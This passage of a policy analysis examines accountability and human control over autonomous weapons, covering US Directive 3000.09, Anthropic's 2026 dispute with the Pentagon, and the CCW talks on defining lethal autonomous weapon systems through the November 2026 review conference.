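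Blycha and colleagues go further and propose logging each automated decision, the version of the rules behind it, a hash of the data it used and any approval by a named officer. A drone out of contact would store these entries and send them when the link returned. This suits the search-and-rescue drone in their example better than a drone that explodes on its target, which would destroy any entries it had not yet sent.

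### The responsibility gap

Knowing who made a decision doesn't settle whether anyone is to blame. Suppose an autonomous weapon mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier and kills people on board. The commander used the weapon within approved limits, the programmers could not have foreseen the error, and nobody can punish a machine. Philosophers and lawyers call this a responsibility gap, because no individual can fairly answer for the wrongful deaths.

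Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) says that courts would struggle to convict an operator for the unpredictable actions of a machine that the operator could not understand, and that civil claims against programmers and developers also face legal barriers. A sealed record could help if nobody knows who launched the weapon or what they saw, but it can't prove criminal intent that nobody had. It might even help to clear everyone involved, by showing that each person acted reasonably on the information available.

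The gap concerns individuals more than states. Nayak and colleagues note that a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces whether a person or a machine carried out the act. They cite the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who has proposed "war torts", under which states would be liable for harm from autonomous weapons even when no individual intended it. This could compensate victims without finding a soldier guilty.

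But states can often avoid consequences even when others know what they did. Nayak and colleagues found that the technical evidence of who was behind eleven state cyber operations was comparatively strong, while compensation and legal consequences were almost absent. Physical attacks may attract more pressure to respond, but a better record of the decision won't help much if no court or government acts on it.

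### Blame for the nearest person

Requiring a named human decision could close the gap in responsibility only formally, by blaming whoever was closest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here the person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

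In a civilian example from 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators criticised both the company's safety practices and the inattention of the driver who was supposed to supervise the car. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

A record of the Patriot crew's shot at the British Tornado would correctly have named the young officer who decided to fire. But it would not have shown who set the overly broad criteria for classifying missiles unless it also covered the software. A useful record therefore has to include the software version, its known faults, who approved it and how long the operator had to decide.

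Gubrud and Altmann's rules carry this risk, because neither the commander nor the operator may escape responsibility by citing a weapon's technical limits. The rules also require the commander to hold fire if they lack enough information to judge the target, and the operator to refuse to use a system that doesn't give them firm control. This is fair if they can refuse without punishment, but much less fair to an operator who has ten seconds to decide and a superior who expects a shot.

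Accountability might still make people more careful beforehand, and experiments outside combat offer some support. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation errors when they expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. In an earlier simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, however, telling professional pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference, though those who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation.

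Deterrence also depends on the chance of an investigation. If a treaty organisation examined one attack in every hundred at random, and the records revealed each violation, a unit would have a 1 per cent chance of being caught after one forbidden autonomous attack and a 63 per cent chance after 100. Random checks could therefore discourage routine cheating, but they would do little to deter a commander tempted to break the rule once in a desperate battle.

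Everyday supervision may matter more to operators than a distant inquiry. If superiors review response times every week but accuracy only after a complaint, operators will have a stronger reason to decide quickly than to decide correctly.

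## What governments require and what the Geneva talks have agreed

National policy mostly determines what superiors demand of an operator. The United States has published one of the most detailed policies, Directive 3000.09. Diplomats in Geneva have spent more than a decade trying to agree on common rules. Neither the directive nor the Geneva drafts would require a person to approve every target.

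### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can differ between weapons and missions, and the judgment can come hours before the strike.

Most of the directive's detailed duties concern design and testing. Testers must check that a weapon works as intended in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete each engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Operators also need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off, but the directive doesn't set a minimum time for a supervisor to use them.

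Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before development and again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary can waive these reviews, but not the legal review.

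The main exemption from senior approval is for supervised weapons that defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against attacks that arrive very fast or in large numbers. The 2023 version added supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Both exemptions cover only weapons that attack objects, not people. The Navy could therefore field a successor to the Phalanx gun without senior approval, but the Army would need it for a drone that hunts for enemy lorries. This distinction is sensible because only the ship's crew is likely to have no time to approve each shot.

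The rule on lost communications covers only semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. If such a weapon loses its link, it must not start attacking targets that no operator had selected. This prevents jamming from turning a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous weapon, but it doesn't stop the military from approving a weapon designed to select targets without a link.

These rules may soon change, since a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered an update. The January 2023 version applies until the Pentagon issues a replacement, and Sari's paper, which cites material from as late as August, still treats it as current.

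### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to restrict autonomous weapons through its contract. Anthropic provided its AI model Claude to the Pentagon on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy called for contracts that allow any lawful use, and Anthropic refused to give up its two limits.

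Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no person involved. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might become important for national defence and offered to help with research on making them reliable. Pentagon officials replied that they did not want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out.

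At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Both rulings were preliminary and concerned the government's treatment of the company, not the merits of autonomous weapons.

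The dispute was mainly about future uses, because the Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that such models already run inside autonomous weapons. The two sides stated similar positions on whether to use the models this way now, but they disagreed about who should be able to change that decision.

At about the same time, OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon that bars the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human decision on every attack, so this clause rules out less than it seems to, and the Pentagon could weaken it further by rewriting the directive. Anthropic's limit would have applied regardless of Pentagon policy, but it covered only Anthropic's own models, and the Pentagon could buy from another company.

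A statute would bind the Pentagon and all its suppliers. Of the measures before Congress in 2026, the Senate committee's draft defence bill would come closest to putting the directive's "appropriate levels" standard into law. The HALO Act would go further on lost communications by barring all unmanned weapons, including autonomous ones, from attacking new targets without a link.

### How the Geneva text took shape

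The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In 2023 they gave a group of governmental experts three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". They left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or something weaker. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group and wrote a "rolling text" that he revised after each round of talks. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December, begins with the warning that nothing has reached consensus until everything has. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems, the group's term.)

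Several versions exist, so it is easy to mistake a proposal for an agreement. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists another rolling text dated 5 June 2026, a draft report of 7 July, a revision of 3 September and a final report. The group adopted only the final report, while the June and July texts show what the chair thought states might accept.

### The argument over "identify, select and engage"

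The June text defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and connected technology "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. The group argued for years about the word "identify". Because "and" joins the three verbs, a weapon must perform all three functions to meet the definition, so each extra verb gives a government another way to argue that its weapon falls outside it.

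Sari finds at least five meanings of "identify" in the group's debates. Applied to the radar-hunting Harpy, they give different answers.

| Meaning of "identify" | Does the Harpy do this by itself? |
|---|---|
| Detect that something is there | Yes |
| Match it against a stored target profile | Yes |
| Confirm that it is the particular target people chose | No, because people chose only a category |
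| Build the target profile | No, people do this before launch |
| Classify the target as lawful | No, people do this before launch |

On the last two readings, hardly any existing weapon would count as autonomous. Even the Harpy would not, although it finds and attacks radars without anyone approving the targets. According to Sari, matching against a profile is now the dominant meaning, but the group never adopted a definition of the word.

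The wording used to define autonomous weapons changed repeatedly. In 2015 the ICRC treated identifying a target as part of selecting it. The expert group's 2019 conclusions listed "identification, selection or engagement", and the "or" could have brought in far more weapons. In May 2025 the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, removed "identify" because he considered it already included in "select". Many delegations welcomed the shorter version because it left fewer loopholes. Others replied that identifying and selecting are separate steps in targeting, and feared that the definition would cover weapons the group had never meant to discuss.

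The verb "identify" returned to the definition in December 2025. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, records that the chair added sub-paragraph 1A to address the concern that the verb would narrow the definition. Under 1A, a weapon can still count as autonomous even if people decided in advance what kinds of target it may attack. This addresses the case in the fourth row of the table, because building a target profile no longer takes the weapon outside the definition.

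But 1A later gained a second sentence. The March 2026 version excluded a weapon if the people carrying out the attack chose "the specific target(s)". By June, 1A also excluded a weapon if they determined a "group of targets". That phrase resembles "specific target groups" in the American definition of semi-autonomous weapons.

It is hard to tell a group of targets from a set of potential targets. If a commander sends a weapon to destroy eight tanks that a drone has just filmed on a road, the weapon is excluded because those tanks are a specific group. If the commander sends it to destroy any tank in a valley, it should be included, because nobody knows which tanks are there. A government could still describe "the tanks in the valley" as a group. The American directive deals with this by ruling out general classes of target. The two sentences of 1A imply the same distinction but leave more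 room for argument.

It is also unclear whether the definition covers defensive weapons. Phalanx seems to meet it, because it searches for, tracks and shoots down missiles without an operator's input. But in 2018 the United Kingdom argued that such systems detect targets within parameters people have set and don't select them by their own reasoning. Governments can also dispute the word "lethal". An earlier draft defined it as the capacity to cause death, but the group dropped that definition in 2025. One country could therefore say that a gun aimed only at missiles isn't a lethal weapon, while another could reply that it would kill the crew of any aircraft it hit by mistake.

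Sari would pay less attention to the verbs and more to how the operator and the machine divide the work. A practical advantage is that the question for every weapon would be which decisions people had made about the target and which they had left to the machine, instead of whether "select" includes "identify".

### When a token approval changes the category

Under the June wording, a weapon is autonomous only if it attacks "without intervention". A weapon may therefore fall outside the definition if a person presses "approve" for each attack, even if that person never examines the target.

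Suppose two drones have the same camera and software. One attacks any vehicle that matches its target profile. The other first shows the operator a picture for half a second, and the operator always approves. The two drones will make almost identical mistakes, but a government could say that the second has a human in the loop and that the proposed rules on autonomous weapons don't apply to it.

Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) discusses a draft in which the chair tried to deal with this problem by also covering weapons with "only nominal human input". The August 2024 version was broad in a different way. It included systems that "support the accomplishment" of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, which could have covered targeting software of the kind used in Gaza. The group dropped that phrase in November 2024, and the June 2026 definition contains neither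 clause.

The concern seems justified, because the definition gives designers an incentive to add a button. A better definition would be hard to write, though, because states would have to agree on when human input is nominal, and a time-based test, like ARI's proposed five-second minimum, doesn't show whether the operator had any independent information. Attackers using weapons outside the definition still have to obey the law of war, including the duty to verify targets. They would avoid only the additional requirements, such as limits on the weapon's area of operation and a means of deactivating it.

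### What the drafts require of people

Paragraph 11 of the June text covers compliance with international law. Paragraph 12, including 12A to 12D, covers the human judgement and control needed for that compliance. Under paragraph 12, this control need not be direct and constant.

The July draft report set out the control requirement in its paragraph 36. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the September session, picks out four parts of it:

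- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether an attack would be lawful and ethical
- limits on the type of target and on the area, duration, scale and number of engagements
- assurance that only a person can change the targets or the limits of the mission
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

A commander could comply by sending a loitering weapon to attack only military radars, within a set area, for two hours and with at most three strikes. Nobody would have to approve each strike. The third requirement would stop the weapon from extending its search area when it lost contact, the way the robot ambulance imagined by Hepworth and colleagues extended its route.

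Of the listed requirements, the fourth comes closest to an abort window, but it doesn't specify how quickly a person must be able to act or what happens under jamming. During the September session, delegations considered wording under which people would remain able to act on their judgement for as long as the weapon was operating. One delegation replied, according to a United Nations transcript, that this seemed to demand constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in practice.

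The objection reads too much into the phrase, because a supervisor can keep the ability to stop a weapon without steering it constantly, as Patriot's operators do in automatic mode. But the delegation was right that the phrase would have had large consequences. No one can intervene after the enemy has cut the communications link, so a strict version would have ruled out autonomous weapons in the conditions where armed forces want them most.

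In den Bosch had raised the same issue in 2025. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked whether people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target. The phrase then under discussion, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", could allow very different arrangements for a ship's gun and a drone over a city. It could also let each government decide what its context called for.

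Other parts of the July draft dealt with the weapon itself. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a ban on using these weapons if the attacker can't anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. States would also have to test them in realistic and varied surroundings and ensure that their operation was predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The December text had dropped that last requirement, and in January Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) asked for it to be restored.

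The July draft also omitted a rule from earlier versions that limited autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. The ICRC wants this limit because the status of other objects can change before the strike. The draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people either. The ICRC proposed wording for both rules but still considered the draft a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty.

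Of the texts with detailed requirements, only the House bill in Washington would make someone check each target against independent information.

| Text | Checking the target | Stopping the attack | Second person or record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No human check of each target if the weapon is autonomous | The weapon breaks off or asks an operator if it can't stay within its limits | Staff must be able to audit the technology, but not who decided each attack |
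| Geneva draft, July 2026 | Limits on targets, and a chain of command able to assess lawfulness | Someone must be able to deactivate the weapon | Traceable operation, but no second person |
| House bill, July 2026 | For five years, a check of each target against information not exclusively from AI | The Pentagon must identify who is responsible for ending an attack | The Pentagon must identify who is responsible for authorising it |

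None of the three sets a minimum time. The gaps in the first column matter less than they might seem, because the law of war already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. No comparable general duty requires a second person or a sealed record, so neither is required unless a text specifically includes it.

### What the expert group adopted in September

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, after meeting past its deadline into the evening. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

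The report was weaker than the July draft. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. In den Bosch still called the result monumental, and said no delegation had got everything it wanted. According to the chair's summary, the report contains a definition, a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on accountability.

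Human Rights Watch had asked the group to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". According to the transcript, in den Bosch described how people exercise "control and human judgment", which attaches "human" only to "judgment". If the report uses the same wording, a government could argue that software may exercise control as long as a person exercised some judgement earlier.

Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the report does not require constant direct human control. According to a United Nations transcript, the Turkish delegate also said that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data. That reading would limit what outsiders could learn from a rule on traceability, because a military might be able to trace a mistake through its own records without letting anyone else see them.

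The group recommended that the Review Conference, a meeting of all the convention's parties that November, endorse the elements and decide by consensus what work to do next. Austria wanted negotiations to come next, and said that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing.

### Where governments and campaigners stand

None of the main participants clearly demands a human decision on every attack. They disagree more about whether to limit autonomous weapons in other ways, and whether those limits should be legally binding.

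| Participant | A human decision on every attack? | Defensive weapons | Binding rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No, "appropriate levels" of judgment | Exempts supervised defences from senior review | Opposed |
| Russia | No, states choose the form of control | Wants no new limits on any autonomous weapon | Opposed |
| China | No, but would ban a narrow class that people can't stop | Would allow those that people can stop | Open to them in principle |
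| United Kingdom | No, involvement suited to the context | Has argued that Phalanx doesn't select targets | Resisted them in November |
| Israel | No, and it makes the Harpy | Relies on supervised defences such as Iron Dome | Resisted them in November |
| States leading the push for a treaty | No, if they keep to the draft they backed | Would permit them within agreed limits | In favour, within a year |
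| ICRC | No, but a person should supervise where feasible | Would permit attacks on missiles and other military objects | In favour |
| Stop Killer Robots | Wants meaningful human control | Focuses its proposed ban on weapons that target people | In favour, within a year |

Ukraine is harder to place. Its forces kept people in the loop in early 2025 because the software made too many false identifications, a reason that weakens as software improves. It also faces daily drone and missile attacks, so it has a strong interest in keeping automatic defences. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, groups Ukraine with European and NATO states, separately from the seven countries that led the campaign for a treaty within a year (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama).

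Russia gave the clearest case against new rules at the September meeting. It said that existing law already covers these weapons fully, that human control is important but each state should choose its form, and that autonomous weapons can reduce harm in war. The law of war does apply to every weapon, but states interpret it differently, for example on how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. Letting each state define human control would add to that problem, because there would be no common standard for judging whether a state has too little.

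China's proposed ban is narrower than it sounds. It would cover only weapons that have several features at once, including that nobody can stop them after they start, so adding an off switch could be enough to exempt a weapon. In September China asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. The group, a coalition of campaigning organisations, also reports that more than 70 states had accepted the expert group's text as a basis for negotiations. But it worries that discussions now focus on compliance with existing law and neglect the broader case for meaningful human control. Its position differs from the ICRC's emphasis on lawfulness, but the two organisations want much the same treaty. Both would prohibit weapons that target people, which the drafts did not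 do.

### The November conference

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and immediately stalled. Russia objected to the agenda, and Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported a dispute over the rights of observers, such as the European Union, which is not a party to the convention. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that Russia kept observers out and that delegates continued informally to get round its veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

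Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority of states backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Delegates then weakened the proposal over the following days to keep everyone's support.

| When | What the proposal would have done |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Start negotiating a legally binding protocol, to finish by 2028 |
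| Thursday evening | Possibly only "consider and formulate" an instrument |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Produce an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument", including prohibitions and restrictions |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" the instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

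Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", the last two terms to be cut. Its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. Negotiators announced the deal at about 4:30 a.m.

News reports disagree about who was to blame. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) named Russia the day before the talks ended, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the result to both Russia and the United States. Both descriptions are fair. Russia blocked the final wording, but the United States had also worked to weaken the text and got a result close to what it wanted. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had also resisted binding rules.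 France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the states that wanted a treaty gave way in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Under the decision they accepted, an expert group will work on an instrument under the law of war and report back in 2028. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) notes that the rules could be binding or optional. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

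The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" probably mattered less than the headlines suggested. Even the 2 a.m. version would have required consensus and left open whether the instrument would be legally binding, so Russia or the United States could have blocked a treaty later. Supporters had made the larger concession hours earlier, when they stopped insisting on a protocol. The decision changes nothing for operators yet, since it does not require a target check, an abort window or a witness. Governments can keep fielding autonomous weapons while the experts meet.

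Treaty supporters have other routes, including Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to negotiate a new protocol, as Stop Killer Robots explains. A majority is 65 of the 128 parties, and before September 66 had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. If all 66 voted for a conference, they would have one vote to spare, but some may be less keen now that others have weakened the text. Even with a conference, supporters couldn't be sure of adopting anything, because the parties customarily decide by consensus.

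States could also negotiate a treaty in the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Stop Killer Robots reports that in October 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in the Assembly's disarmament committee. The organisation Article 36 had already pointed to the Assembly in 2024 as a place where nobody could block progress. A treaty negotiated there could ban autonomous weapons that target people and set firm limits on the rest, but it would bind only the states that joined. Most countries joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which governments negotiated outside the CCW, but the United States, Russia and China did not.
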